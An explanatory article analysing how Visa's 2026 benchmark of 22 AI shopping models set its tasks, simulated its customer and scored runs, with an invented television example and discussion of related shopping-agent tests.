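# How Visa's November 2026 test of 22 AI shopping models set and scored its tasks

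## What Visa tested and what it published

The Visa Agentic Commerce Benchmark tests how well AI models shop on behalf of people. The payments company Visa released it on 5 November 2026, with results for 22 models from 12 laboratories. Each model had to talk with a simulated customer, work out what the customer needed, and then either choose a product or decline to buy. In its press release, Visa (2026) reported that the models failed 42.8% of their attempts. The meaning of that figure depends on the tasks Visa set and what it counted as a success.

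In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Testers give the same tasks to several systems and compare the scores. The rule matters as much as the tasks, because a tester who gave partial credit for a nearly suitable television would get different scores from the same conversations.

"Agentic commerce" is the industry's name for shopping in which software acts for the buyer. Axios' *Visa preps for AI holiday shoppers, agentic commerce* (2025) described it as a digital assistant that browses, compares and buys for its user. The term is used loosely, and can mean an assistant that suggests headphones and leaves payment to a person, or one that pays by itself. Most products companies have launched so far keep a person involved, as Visa's chief product and strategy officer, Jack Forestell, wrote in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (2026).

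The benchmark scores models, and a model is only part of what a shopper uses. A model is the underlying AI system, such as a version of Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. A company builds a consumer product around a model by adding its own instructions, a search function, links to shops, some way to pay and perhaps a memory of past purchases. The press often calls both "agents", which obscures the difference. ChatGPT is a product, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa would supply payment authorisation and fraud monitoring for purchases made through it. A model's score in Visa's test doesn't measure how well a shopping service running on that model performs, since the service may give it better or worse tools.

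### The outline of the test

Visa wrote 15 scenarios for the first round. A scenario is one shopping task with a fixed customer and a fixed list of requirements the product must meet, such as a budget limit. The products were televisions, laptops and what Visa calls a personal care appliance, which Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, described more specifically as a hair appliance. Every model attempted every scenario three times, making 45 attempts, or runs, per model. Visa repeated the scenarios because a model can do a task well once and badly the next time.

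Visa assumes that people often start shopping without knowing exactly what they want. For example, someone may know they need a television but have no idea what specifications to look for. At a company event in June, Forestell gave a much easier example of shopping through ChatGPT, in which a customer asks for wireless headphones under $150. In the benchmark, the customer leaves out details such as the price limit, and the model has to ask for them.

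A run in one of the television scenarios goes like this:

1. **Opening request.** The simulated shopper, an AI program that plays the customer, asks for help choosing a television. It volunteers a few facts and keeps others back.
2. **Questions and answers.** The model asks questions and the simulated shopper answers them. Visa gave the shopper its list of requirements beforehand, and the model has to draw out the hidden ones, which the shopper does not mention at the start.
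3. **Choice or refusal.** The model settles on a product or makes a no-purchase decision, which is correct when nothing on offer meets the requirements.
4. **Scoring.** The run passes only if the model uncovered every requirement and also made the right decision about buying.

Roberts adds that the model had to elicit the missing information "in a reasonable time", so a model that kept asking questions would presumably not have scored well.

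Using a program as the customer let Visa repeat the same 15 customers for all 22 models, where human volunteers would have grown tired or changed their story. It also made the test somewhat less realistic, because a real shopper can misremember a specification or change their mind on hearing the price, while the program works from a fixed list of requirements. The program's wording may also vary between runs, so two runs of one scenario can have the same requirements but different conversations.

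### Where the test stops

The benchmark covers product discovery, the part of shopping in which a person with a vague idea of what they want settles on a product. Rubail Birwadker, Visa's global head of growth, told Roberts that product discovery is only one part of agent shopping. Visa plans to extend the test to checkout, payment and order placement, and to add more scenarios and product categories.

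In Visa's results, a "purchase" means that the model decided to buy, before any payment was made. The 42.8% therefore doesn't cover problems such as a wrong delivery address, a duplicate order or a fraudulent seller. Leaving out payment can also make the models look worse than a shopper would find them. When a person still has to approve the payment, they might notice that the laptop is too expensive, and the benchmark includes no such check.

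The scores also depend on the instructions each model received, the tools it could use, and where the products came from. A model told to ask questions before recommending anything will probably uncover more than one told only to be helpful. The source of the products matters most for the refusals. If the models chose from a fixed list, the testers could check every item and confirm that none was suitable. On the live web, prices and stock change daily, so a refusal that was correct one day might be wrong a few days later. The press release only outlines the test and omits these details, and Visa refers readers to its whitepaper for more depth. The release and Roberts's article do show that the models worked through conversation, that another AI program played the customer, and that Visa recorded what each run cost.

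### What Visa published

Apart from the press release, the material is on a Visa website called Visa Payments Frontier, which has the whitepaper, replays of the models' attempts, and a version of the test that the public can try. The release invites visitors to attempt the benchmark themselves, which would put them in the model's place, but Roberts describes the public version as a chance to interact with the agents from the study.

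The replays are the most useful of these for anyone who doubts the headline figure, because they show what a percentage cannot, such as whether a model forgot to ask about the budget or asked and then ignored the answer. Openness also has a drawback, because developers who know the scenarios can tune their models to them, deliberately or not, and Visa has shared the benchmark with leading model providers for comment. If Visa reuses the same 15 scenarios in a later round, better scores will be harder to interpret.

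Visa announced the benchmark in Taiwan a week after the American release. A Taiwanese news report, *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」* (蘇, 2026), names Visa Research as the whitepaper's publisher. It describes the same 22 models and 15 scenarios but gives a different failure rate, 43.4%, without explaining why.

In its release, Visa calls the benchmark "first-of-its-kind". A footnote explains that it is the first agentic commerce benchmark in which a run passes only if the model discovers all the requirements and decides correctly whether to buy. Earlier shopping tests exist. *EComAgentBench* (2026), a paper that introduces another shopping test, traces them back to WebShop in 2022 and covers several recent ones, including one that also has a simulated user.

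Fortune published Roberts's article on the day of the release, under a headline about agents that "messed up nearly 50% of the time". Roberts described success as buying a television that matched the shopper's needs, which leaves out the runs where the right answer was to buy nothing. On 19 November, the Brazilian magazine Veja ran Alvaro Leme's column *Agentes de IA naufragam em teste de compras autônomas promovido pela Visa* (Leme, 2026). Its title refers to AI agents foundering in a test of "autonomous purchases", which is too broad a description for a test of product discovery.

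### Visa's stake in the result

Visa has a commercial interest in what it tested. It earns fees on payments that pass over its network, and it has spent more than a year preparing that network for software that buys things. In October 2025 it introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps shops tell legitimate shopping agents from malicious bots. Its wider portfolio of services for agent shopping, Visa Intelligent Commerce, includes payment credentials that let an agent pay without seeing the customer's card details. By September 2026, according to Forestell, the portfolio had more than 100 partner companies, and more than 150 card issuers were testing agent payments. The analyst firm 451 Research, in a report that Visa hosts, called one of the newer services an effort to become a "foundational infrastructure provider" for the field. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI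 Agents* (2026) reports that a Visa executive announced a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for AI agents, seventeen days after the benchmark came out.

In August, before the benchmark existed, the directory Ora (2026) listed the Visa Payments Frontier website as a set of case studies with a contact form that created sales leads for Visa's staff.

Visa describes the benchmark as "complementary research" to benefit the industry and says it is not directly part of Visa Intelligent Commerce. It denies that the results show AI agents are unready for commerce, pointing out that the best models passed more than four in five attempts. But Birwadker told Roberts, "We're not there yet from a trust or technology perspective."

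Visa's headline announced that almost half of the test runs failed, which a company seeking only to promote agent shopping probably would not have chosen. Visa may still have a commercial reason to promote it, because more purchases by agents could mean more payments for Visa to process. The public ranking also gives the laboratories a reason to improve their models at shopping, and Visa presents the benchmark as a roadmap towards that improvement.

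The opposite reading is that Visa gains when people see that trust is lacking, because it sells trust. Its Trust Index, a Harris Poll survey of 2,065 American consumers conducted for Visa in May 2026, found that 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them. The figure rose to 61% with Visa securing the transaction. The press release describes the failed runs, then cites the 23%, then presents Visa Intelligent Commerce as the remedy. Another Visa executive, Andrew Torre, has argued that added services, not smarter models, will decide whether agent shopping works at scale, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Says AI Can Shop*.

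One step in that argument is weak, because the survey question was about payments and the benchmark stops before payment. In the failed runs, the models didn't ask the right questions or didn't choose properly, and a secure credential doesn't help a model work out which television the customer needs. Consent and dispute controls, which Visa is also building, would help more because a buyer could stop or reverse a bad purchase, but they wouldn't make the model any better at shopping.

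The results are also somewhat at odds with what Visa's leaders had said two months earlier. Forestell wrote in September that the obstacle was not the capability of the models, and that AI could already find products "quite well". The day before his essay appeared, the chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told an investor conference that people were adopting AI for shopping but not yet for autonomous payments, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*. Visa's own test then found that models often failed at finding products. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Visa built the benchmark to confirm its sales pitch, although the result does little harm to a company that sells reassurance.

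Visa could have acted on either motive without falsifying a run. It decided what each customer needed, how much information the simulated shopper withheld and what a model had to do to pass, and changing any of these could change the failure rate substantially. These choices are the first place to check for a slant in either direction.

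## The television task: what the customer says and what the model must find out

Visa's press release describes one of the 15 scenarios in some detail. A customer asks for help choosing a new television. They mention that a relative has recommended a brand and that they hold a membership with what Visa calls a "third-party supplier". The model has to find out the rest: the budget, which formats the television must be compatible with, whether it must support a video format called HDR10+ for family videos, and what it must do for gaming.

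The customer volunteers two facts, a relative's brand recommendation and a membership with a "supplier", but neither narrows the choice much. The relative may have recommended the brand because it suited their own living room, so a model that starts by searching for it is relying on the weakest information in the conversation. The membership could matter more. If the "supplier" is something like a warehouse club, members may get lower prices or longer return periods, so the model should ask about it. Visa could also have included the membership as a distraction.

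The customer doesn't mention a budget, but that is easy to deal with because any shop assistant would ask about it. HDR10+ is harder, because a model is unlikely to raise it unless it knows that televisions differ in HDR10+ support and asks what the family plays on the screen.

### Do Fortune's examples belong to the same customer?

Roberts gives a partly different list. He writes that Visa assigned TV shoppers attributes such as compatibility with a child's gaming console, a 30-day return window and Dolby Vision, another video format. He may have drawn these examples from several television scenarios, since he writes "TV shoppers" in the plural.

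Dolby Vision very probably belongs to the scenario in the press release. Where the American text has "format compatibility", the Taiwanese report by 蘇 lists Dolby Vision, along with HDR10+ for family videos and gaming performance. The rest of that passage follows Visa's wording closely. The "gaming capabilities" in the release probably refers to the child's console, though a second television customer could also have a child who plays games.

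The return window may not belong to this task, since only Roberts mentions it. It would fit a customer with a membership, because return periods depend on the shop rather than the television, but this is a guess. If it does belong, the model has to compare sellers as well as televisions.

### Two formats that do nearly the same job

HDR10+ and Dolby Vision are kinds of high dynamic range, or HDR, a way of storing video so that highlights can be very bright while dark areas keep their detail. Many televisions can't reach the brightness at which a studio finished a film, so they compress the picture into the range they can show. The basic standard, HDR10, supplies one set of brightness figures for the whole film, so a television that dims everything to fit one explosion may make a candlelit scene too dark. HDR10+ and Dolby Vision add figures for individual scenes or frames, which the television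 uses to adjust the picture as the film plays.

HDR10+ and Dolby Vision are commercial rivals. Samsung helped to create HDR10+, which manufacturers can use without paying a royalty on each set, while Dolby Laboratories charges for Dolby Vision. For years Samsung has left Dolby Vision off its televisions, while LG and Sony have offered Dolby Vision without HDR10+. Panasonic, Philips, TCL and Hisense have sold televisions with both, though not in every model or country. This was true through 2025, but a brand can change its policy with a new range, so an AI model ought to check the specification of the exact set.

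The rivalry continues with newer versions of both formats. *HDR10+ Advanced arrives on Samsung TVs in days* (Henderson, August 2026) reported that Samsung would be the first to roll out an upgraded HDR10+, which competes with Dolby Vision 2. Dolby is using a partly automated process to bring its new version to more titles, according to TechRadar's *Will there be enough Dolby Vision 2 HDR content?* *Parks Study* (Kurz, October 2026) reported that manufacturers and streaming services use HDR to distinguish themselves on picture quality, which may be one reason a brand would back a single format. The newer versions also give a shopping model another way to make a mistake, since a customer who says "Dolby Vision" may or may not mean the latest one.

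A customer who needs only one of the formats has plenty of choice, but one who needs both would have had to rule out the 2025 ranges from Samsung, LG and Sony, three of the brands a relative is most likely to recommend. Visa's release doesn't name the recommended brand, but if it is one of these, the customer's requirements may exclude it. A family with Samsung phones and iPhones could reasonably want a television that handles both formats, since some Samsung phones can record video in HDR10+ and recent iPhones record in Dolby Vision.

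In practice the loss would usually be small. A television without HDR10+ will normally still play an HDR10+ video as ordinary HDR10, and some families would never notice the difference. But in a benchmark with a fixed list of requirements, the missing format disqualifies the set.

### An invented example

The customer and the televisions below are invented, to show how one missing question can change the right answer.

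| Invented television | Price | Dolby Vision | HDR10+ | Highest refresh rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessaro T3 | $640 | Yes | Yes | 60 Hz |
| Corvane 55 | $780 | No | Yes | 120 Hz |
| Lumeo 55 | $790 | Yes | No | 120 Hz |
| Tessaro T5 | $870 | Yes | Yes | 120 Hz |
| Halden One | $1,150 | Yes | Yes | 120 Hz |

The customer begins, "I need a new TV. My brother swears by Corvane, and I'm a member of a warehouse club." The model asks how much they want to spend. "Nine hundred dollars at most," they reply, which rules out the Halden. When the model asks what they watch, the customer says they mostly stream films and want Dolby Vision, which rules out the Corvane. The model then asks about games. The customer's daughter has a console that can send 120 pictures a second, and they want a screen that can show them all. This rules out the cheaper Tessaro, which refreshes only 60 times a second.

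Two televisions are left. The Lumeo costs $80 less and fits everything the customer has said, so the model could sensibly recommend it. But suppose the model first asks, "Do you ever play your own videos on the TV?" The customer answers, "All the time, of the kids. They're in HDR10+." The Lumeo doesn't support that format, so the right answer is now the Tessaro T5.

A model that stopped one question earlier would have failed because it lacked a fact about the family. Better research into televisions wouldn't have helped, since it already had the Lumeo's full specification. It couldn't have passed by guessing the T5 either, because Visa requires the model to uncover every requirement.

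In Visa's results, the five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% of their runs on average, against 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Part of that gap follows from the scoring rule. The five that uncovered the most still failed about three runs in ten, so they either missed some requirements or chose badly after finding them.

### What the simulated shopper will and won't reveal

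How hard it is to get the hidden requirements out of the simulated shopper depends on the rules it follows when the model asks.

One of those rules is how long the model can keep asking questions. Roberts's phrase "in a reasonable time" implies a limit, but neither he nor the press release gives a number of questions or turns. With a generous limit, a model could find everything by going through a checklist of screen size, sound, wall mounting, formats, consoles, delivery and returns, though most people would leave before it finished. A tight limit would force the model to work out which questions are likely to matter for this customer, which is closer to what a good salesperson does.

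A model can also save turns by putting eight questions into one message. A program playing the customer may answer all eight, whereas a person reading on a phone may well answer only two. The test favours models that send long questionnaires if Visa's shopper answers everything it is asked, but a long questionnaire saves no turns if the shopper answers only one question at a time.

Vague questions raise a similar problem. A model might ask, "Is there anything else that matters to you?" If the shopper responds by reading out the rest of its list, that one question replaces five specific ones, and the scenario mostly tests whether a model asks it. If the shopper says it can't think of anything, the model has to bring up video formats itself, which requires some knowledge of televisions. The scores weakly suggest that the shopper doesn't reveal everything in response to one open question, because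 the best models passed only 82.2% of runs and the figure would probably be higher if it did. But the models may also have seldom asked. The replays on Visa's website are the place to check.

The press release names the laptop and the personal care appliance but leaves the customers' requirements to the whitepaper and the replays. The television scenario doesn't show how hard those two tasks were. A laptop has many specifications that interact, such as weight, memory and the software it can run, and a customer may hint at any of them by mentioning a commute or a video-editing course. A hair appliance has fewer numbers to compare, and the hidden requirement could be personal, such as hair type or a plan to use it abroad on a different voltage. These examples are illustrations, not Visa's requirements, but they suggest that a model could be good at one product and poor at another.

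### A customer who knows exactly what they want

Visa built the test around people who don't yet know what they want, but its simulated shopper does know and withholds some of it. The test therefore measures whether a model can draw out existing requirements, and is a weaker test of whether it can help someone form them.

A parent who films the children on a phone may never have heard of HDR10+. To help, a model would have to ask which phone the parent uses, work out what format it records in, and explain whether that format is worth paying for. The model can skip these steps if the shopper has "HDR10+" on its list and says so when asked about videos. Visa could have made the scenario considerably more lifelike by instructing the shopper to talk about phones and children and never name the format.

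Real customers also change their requirements as they shop. Someone with a $900 limit might pay $930 for a much better screen, or give up HDR10+ to save $80 after learning that the videos will play anyway. *RealWorldShop* (2026), another shopping test that hides the customer's constraints from the model, allows for such changes. It instructs the model to track hard constraints, soft preferences and negotiable constraints separately, and to notice when an earlier candidate no longer suits what the customer wants. Visa's list is fixed, so a model that persuaded the customer to accept a sensible compromise might fail the run for it.

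Researchers have started to measure how closely AI-simulated users resemble people. The largest comparison here is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It uses τ-bench, a test of customer-service models in which an AI program normally plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight or return an order. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the same customers across 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users, keeping the customer-service model the same.

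They combined six measurements into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour: how users talk, how much information they give at a time, how they seek clarification and how they react to errors. For each behaviour, they took the values for people and for simulated users, divided twice the smaller value by the sum of the two, and multiplied by 100. If people showed a behaviour at a rate of 20 and simulated users at a rate of 40, the score would be 2 × 20 ÷ 60 × 100, or about 67. The other two measurements compare how often the tasks succeeded and how users rated the service afterwards.

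The best simulated user, which ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike, and showed little real uncertainty. When the customer-service model made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly where people would object. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode", in which models succeed more often than they would with people. Using a more capable model as the customer didn't reliably help.

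The most worrying finding for Visa's design is that simulated users tend to give complete information early. The television scenario depends on the shopper holding things back. Visa's shopper has a plan for what to volunteer, which should counteract this tendency, but a program that tends to be helpful might still mention the console while answering a question about the budget. A model would then learn a hidden requirement without asking about it in one run and have to ask in the next. A shopper that follows its plan too rigidly could reveal less than any real customer would, making the test unrealistically hard.

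*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of model to play the customer can substantially affect the measured success rate. The researchers kept GPT-4o as the customer-service model on the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench and changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The failure rate in Visa's test may also depend on its choice of simulated customer.

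The same researchers then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen these to range evenly from tasks where the model always failed with a simulated customer to tasks where it always succeeded, so the simulated success rate averaged 50%. With American participants the rate was 45.2%, but the differences on individual tasks were larger and partly cancelled out in the average. With people, the model succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be luck, because the researchers had picked tasks the model had failed five times out of five, but that wouldn't explain the drop on the moderate ones.

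Success also varied by dialect: it was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated customer represented the second group less accurately. A benchmark with one simulated shopper can't detect this kind of difference unless its designers make the shopper speak in different ways.

Neither study settles how realistic Visa's shopper is. Both concern customer service, in which a person wants a particular order changed, and choosing a television is a more open-ended task. Seshadri and colleagues also used an older customer-service model than those in Visa's ranking. The human participants in the studies role-played from written instructions, so they too had something like a fixed list. The studies therefore compare programs with people who have been told what they want, and they provide little evidence about people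 who haven't made up their minds. I suspect programs differ more from undecided people, but these studies can't confirm it.

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) examines whether AI agents can stand in for customers when researchers evaluate shopping assistants. It bases its simulation on a study with real users because earlier approaches lacked that grounding. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports that few researchers had directly compared simulated and human users in interactive settings, even though many used simulated users as substitutes for people.

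There is still a good case for using a program as the customer. One person would have had to explain the same television problem 66 times, and if Visa had shared the work among several people, one model might have got more talkative customers than another. A program's faults affect all the models, so comparing two models is probably safer than predicting how often either would fail with the public. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* cites earlier work that made a similar comparison, in which simulated users could detect which version of a website was easier to use.

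The protection isn't complete, since some models may do better with a particular shopper. A model that asks short, direct questions could do well with one program and badly with another. Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results with several models playing the user. Visa could do this by running its 15 scenarios again with a second shopper.

The time people would need is a weaker argument for using only a program to play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* gives its participants' expected time as 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations, or a little over nine minutes each. At that pace, people could play the customer in the television scenario three times with each of the 22 models in about ten hours in total.

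## When the right product still counts as a failure

Suppose the model in the invented television example asks about the budget, the streaming and the console, but never about the family's own videos. Two sets still fit the answers, the Lumeo and the Tessaro T5, and the model recommends the Tessaro because a set that plays more formats seems safer. Under Visa's rule the run fails, even though the customer gets a television that meets all their requirements, including the one the model never found out about.

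To pass, a run must include "discovery of every task-defined customer requirement" as well as a correct decision, according to the footnote to Visa's press release. A model that chooses the right product but misses a requirement therefore fails. "Task-defined" means that whoever wrote the scenario set the list of requirements, so a model can't fail for missing a need that Visa left off.

| Every requirement uncovered? | Correct decision? | Example with the invented customer | Result |
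|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Asks about everything and picks the Tessaro T5 | Pass |
| Yes | No | Asks about everything, then picks the Halden, which is $250 over budget | Fail |
| No | Yes | Never asks about the videos, but picks the Tessaro T5 | Fail |
| No | No | Never asks about the videos and picks the Lumeo | Fail |

Visa counts all three runs as failures, though only a customer who ended up with the Halden or the Lumeo would have reason to complain. The Tessaro run would have passed under Roberts's description of success, which mentions only a matching television.

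### Lucky guesses

Visa says it requires discovery to "prevent lucky guesses". The invented shop has six possible answers, five televisions and a refusal, so a model choosing at random would be right about one time in six. A model could do much better by asking only for the budget and buying the best-equipped television the customer can afford, which in this shop is the Tessaro T5. If Visa scored only the decision, that model could pass this scenario after learning one fact about the customer. It would also buy the Tessaro for customers who have no HDR10+ videos and could have had the Lumeo for $80 less.

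Visa's explanation, which calls for "enough information to justify" the decision, is slightly looser than the rule in its footnote, which calls for every requirement. The Taiwanese report by 蘇 is closer to the footnote, saying that the model must not guess before it fully understands what the customer needs.

The difference matters most when the right answer is to buy nothing. If the customer can spend only $500 and every set in the shop costs more, the budget is enough reason to decline, whatever the customer would say about the console. But a model that declines without asking about the console still fails if the console is on the list.

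The two standards differ less for purchases, because an unknown requirement could always rule out the TV the model has chosen. The exception is a product that would suit the customer whatever they answered. The Tessaro plays both HDR formats, so a model can justify choosing it without asking which one the customer needs, but by the footnote's wording the model still fails.

### How strict "every" is

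If a scenario has six requirements and a model has a 0.9 probability of uncovering each one, independently of the others, it will uncover all six in 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of its runs. It will therefore fail nearly half its runs even if it never chooses a wrong product. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Visa's data.

| Chance of uncovering each requirement | All of 4 | All of 6 | All of 8 |
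|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 26% | 17% |
| 90% | 66% | 53% | 43% |
| 95% | 81% | 74% | 66% |

Visa's release lists four requirements for the television scenario, but it introduces three of them with "such as", so the full list may be longer. If the 30-day return window that Roberts mentions is a requirement of the same customer, there are at least five.

Real requirements aren't independent. If a model either works through a thorough checklist or hardly asks anything, its misses will fall in the same few runs. It could then find 90% of requirements overall and all six in as many as 90% of runs. If it never misses more than one requirement per run, it finds all six in only 40% of runs. The figure would also be 40% if it found five of the six every time and only sometimes found the last, which seems quite likely for something like HDR10+. So a model that finds 90% of requirements could have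 a pass rate anywhere between 40% and 90%, even before any mistakes in choosing a television.

The rule also widens the gaps between models' scores. The best models in Visa's test passed 82.2% of their runs and the worst passed 28.9%. If every scenario had six independent requirements and every failure came from missing at least one, the best models would have uncovered about 97% of requirements and the worst about 81%. Some failures surely came from bad choices, so the actual discovery rates would be higher if the other assumptions held. A model that ranks low may still uncover most of what the customer wants.

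Partial credit might change the ranking. A tester could, for example, give a model five-sixths of a point for uncovering five of six requirements. If one model uncovered exactly five in every run, and another uncovered all six in half its runs and only three in the rest, the first would score 83% and the second 75%. Under Visa's rule, the first would never pass, while the second could pass in up to half its runs.

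Whether all-or-nothing scoring or partial credit is fairer depends on the requirements. If each one is a condition the customer will not give up, a television that meets five of the six is unsuitable, and partial credit overstates how well the model did. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper that proposes a test of shops' websites, uses an equally strict rule for a similar reason. The test rates whether a site publishes enough for a buyer's agent to settle each criterion, such as the total price, the return terms and the delivery date, and counts a task as sufficient only if the agent can settle all of them. A clear price doesn't help much if the agent can't tell whether the customer can return the product. But if a requirement is really a preference, as HDR10+ would be for many families, all-or-nothing scoring is too harsh.

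A developer can't tell from either kind of score what to fix. *EComAgentBench* criticizes earlier shopping tests, including those that give partial credit, for not showing where a failed requirement came from. Its own scoring sheets label each requirement with its source so that developers can trace failures. The equivalent for Visa's test would be a list of how often a model failed to discover each requirement. A model that always missed the return window would be easier to fix than one that missed something different each time.

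### Who decides that a requirement was uncovered

Visa doesn't say in its release whether a program, an AI judge or a person decided which items on the list the model uncovered in each run, or whether anyone checked those decisions. The whitepaper is the place to look for both answers.

The simplest method would be a program that marks off a requirement when the simulated shopper reveals it. This treats every model alike and needs little judgement. It also gives a model credit for facts the shopper reveals unprompted, even if the model ignores them, though a model that ignored the budget would probably choose badly and fail anyway.

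An AI judge could read the whole conversation and grade more flexibly. If the customer mentions filming the children on a recent iPhone, a model may work out that Dolby Vision matters without asking about formats, and a judge could count that as discovery. But judges make mistakes, and wrongly marking a single requirement as missed would fail the whole run. If a judge did this for 2% of the requirements a model had discovered, about 11% of runs that discovered all six requirements would fail because of grading errors.

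People could have done it too. The 22 models had 45 runs each, which makes 990 conversations. At five minutes per conversation, one person could read them all in a little over two working weeks. That would be tedious, but a company like Visa could easily afford it.

The method also affects what counts as uncovering a requirement. A requirement that the shopper volunteers in the opening message presumably counts as known, although the footnote doesn't cover this case. It is less clear whether the model gets credit when the shopper reveals a requirement while answering a question about something else. A program that tracks what the shopper reveals would give credit, but a judge told to look for a relevant question might not. Such cases could be fairly common, because simulated users readily volunteer information.

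Another borderline case is a recommendation made to find out what is wrong with it, as salespeople often do: "I'd go for the Lumeo, unless you have HDR10+ videos." Suppose the customer does have them. The model fails if the run ends at the first recommendation, but if the conversation can continue, the recommendation was a good way to ask about the videos.

The usual way to check grading is to have two people separately grade a sample of the conversations, then compare their answers with each other and with the official results. Outsiders could try this with the replays on Visa's website if they can also see each customer's list of requirements. A random sample of 100 failed runs would give a reasonable estimate of how many were wrongly graded. If 10 of the 100 were, the share among all failed runs would probably be between about 4% and 16%.

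Some runs will stay doubtful however carefully people read them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* has a separate "unknown" rating and publishes each score with bounds that allow for missing evidence. Visa could similarly calculate the failure rate twice, counting the doubtful runs first as passes and then as failures. If the two rates were close, the grading of those runs would hardly affect the result.

### Why the models that found out more passed more often

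Under the heading "The more you know", Visa's release reports 70.2% for the five models that uncovered the most and 44.4% for the five that uncovered the least. 蘇 gives 68% for the first group and the same 44.4% for the second. A natural conclusion is that models that ask more choose better televisions.

Uncovering more requirements may well help models make the right decision, but we can't tell from these numbers, because Visa counts discovery as part of a pass. Suppose two models both make the right decision in 75% of their runs, regardless of what they have uncovered. If one uncovers every requirement in 94% of its runs, it passes 0.75 × 0.94, or about 70%, of them. If the other does so in 59% of its runs, it passes about 44%. That difference is almost as large as the gap Visa found, even though both models' customers get a suitable result equally often.

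Information probably does make a difference. In a sensibly written scenario, at least some of the hidden requirements rule out products that otherwise look fine, as HDR10+ rules out the Lumeo. The example shows only that the pass rates would look much the same whether or not information made a difference.

Even if Visa had compared decisions alone, a more capable model may be better at both asking questions and reading specifications, so the two would go together without one causing the other. Roberts reports that the agents with more advanced models did best. The five models that cost the most per run passed 67.1% of their runs, against 50.2% for the five cheapest, and some of the expensive models could also be among the five that uncovered the most.

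A better comparison would be between runs of the same scenario by the same model. Each model ran each scenario three times, and will sometimes have uncovered everything in one run and missed something in another. If its decisions were usually right in the complete runs and often wrong in the incomplete ones, that would be decent evidence that the missing facts mattered. Three runs is very few, but Visa could combine the results from all 330 pairs of models and scenarios.

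Visa would learn more by giving each model the customer's full list at the start and seeing what it chose. A model that failed half its ordinary runs but chose correctly 95% of the time with the list would have a problem with asking questions. If it still chose badly, asking better questions wouldn't be enough to fix its choices.

### Has the customer been failed?

A customer who receives a television that fits the budget, plays the children's videos and suits the console has what they wanted. They will probably never know that the model didn't ask about the videos, and they might be grateful for fewer questions. Questions take time, and some do little good, such as asking whether a television must connect to the internet in a shop where they all do. If a model is required to ask every question regardless of its value, it can lose marks for being efficient.

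Visa's rule can reasonably be defended because the model will serve other customers, and one good result is weak evidence for a method that works only when the customer happens to want what the model assumed. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes penicillin without asking about allergies will not harm most patients, but this is still not good practice. The comparison exaggerates the danger, since buying the wrong television is much less serious and the customer can usually return it.

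Running a scenario three times catches most lucky guesses, because a model that guesses between two televisions has only a one-in-eight chance of being right every time. But it doesn't catch a model that always buys the best-equipped television. Because the customer is the same in all three runs, that model will be right every time if that television suits the customer.

Visa could expose such habits without a discovery rule by writing its scenarios in pairs. The two customers in a pair would open with the same words but differ in one hidden requirement. For example, one needs a television that fits a narrow alcove, the other needs a screen large enough to watch from across a big room, and no set in the shop suits both. A model that doesn't ask about the space can't tell the customers apart, so on average it can't be right more than half the time. A correct decision would then be good evidence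 that the model had asked, so Visa could score the decision alone. The method wouldn't work for video formats, because a set that supports both formats suits everyone who can afford it.

As the test stands, the discovery rule is a sensible safeguard for measuring how soundly a model shops. But most people will take a failure rate for AI shoppers to mean how many customers would end up with the wrong product, and the rule makes the rate a poor measure of that.

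To choose between the two readings, we would need to know the share of failed runs in which the model made the right decision without uncovering every hidden factor. If it were 10%, the models would have decided correctly in 61.5% of all runs, only a little above the 57.2% that passed. If it were 50%, they would have decided correctly in 78.6%, and the main finding would be that models often make the right decision without uncovering everything. Roberts writes that in many cases the agents bought the wrong product or suggested nothing suitable, so the share is well short of 100%. The release doesn't narrow it further, since Visa groups unsuitable products with incomplete discovery when describing failed runs that ended in a purchase. Visa should be able to calculate the share, because it ranked the models by how many hidden factors they uncovered and had to judge their decisions to score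 the runs.

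## When nothing fits, and when the model buys anyway

Suppose the customer in the invented television example can spend $800 instead of $900, and nothing else changes. The Tessaro T5, previously the right answer, is now $70 over budget, and the Halden costs even more. The other three sets each lack a feature the family needs, so the right decision is to buy nothing.

When no product fits, Visa's instruction is that the model "should opt not to buy". Without such scenarios, a test would never penalise a model for always buying, and declining could only lose the model marks. *CAVEAT* (2026) has this limitation. It tests shopping agents in shops that steer them towards particular products. Exactly one product in each task meets every criterion, and an agent that ends without an order fails. This design suits a test of whether agents find the best product despite the steering, but it can't show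 whether they would decline to buy when nothing was worth buying.

If the right answer were always to refuse, the test would have the opposite flaw. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by pairing its tasks, which include sending emails and changing flights. The two versions of each task differ in only one detail, and the model should act in one and hold back in the other. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both versions right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Visa could build a similar pair from the $900 customer and the $800 customer. The paper also describes concurrent work by Luo, Wen and Wang, who adapted WebShop so that the item the customer wants is sometimes missing.

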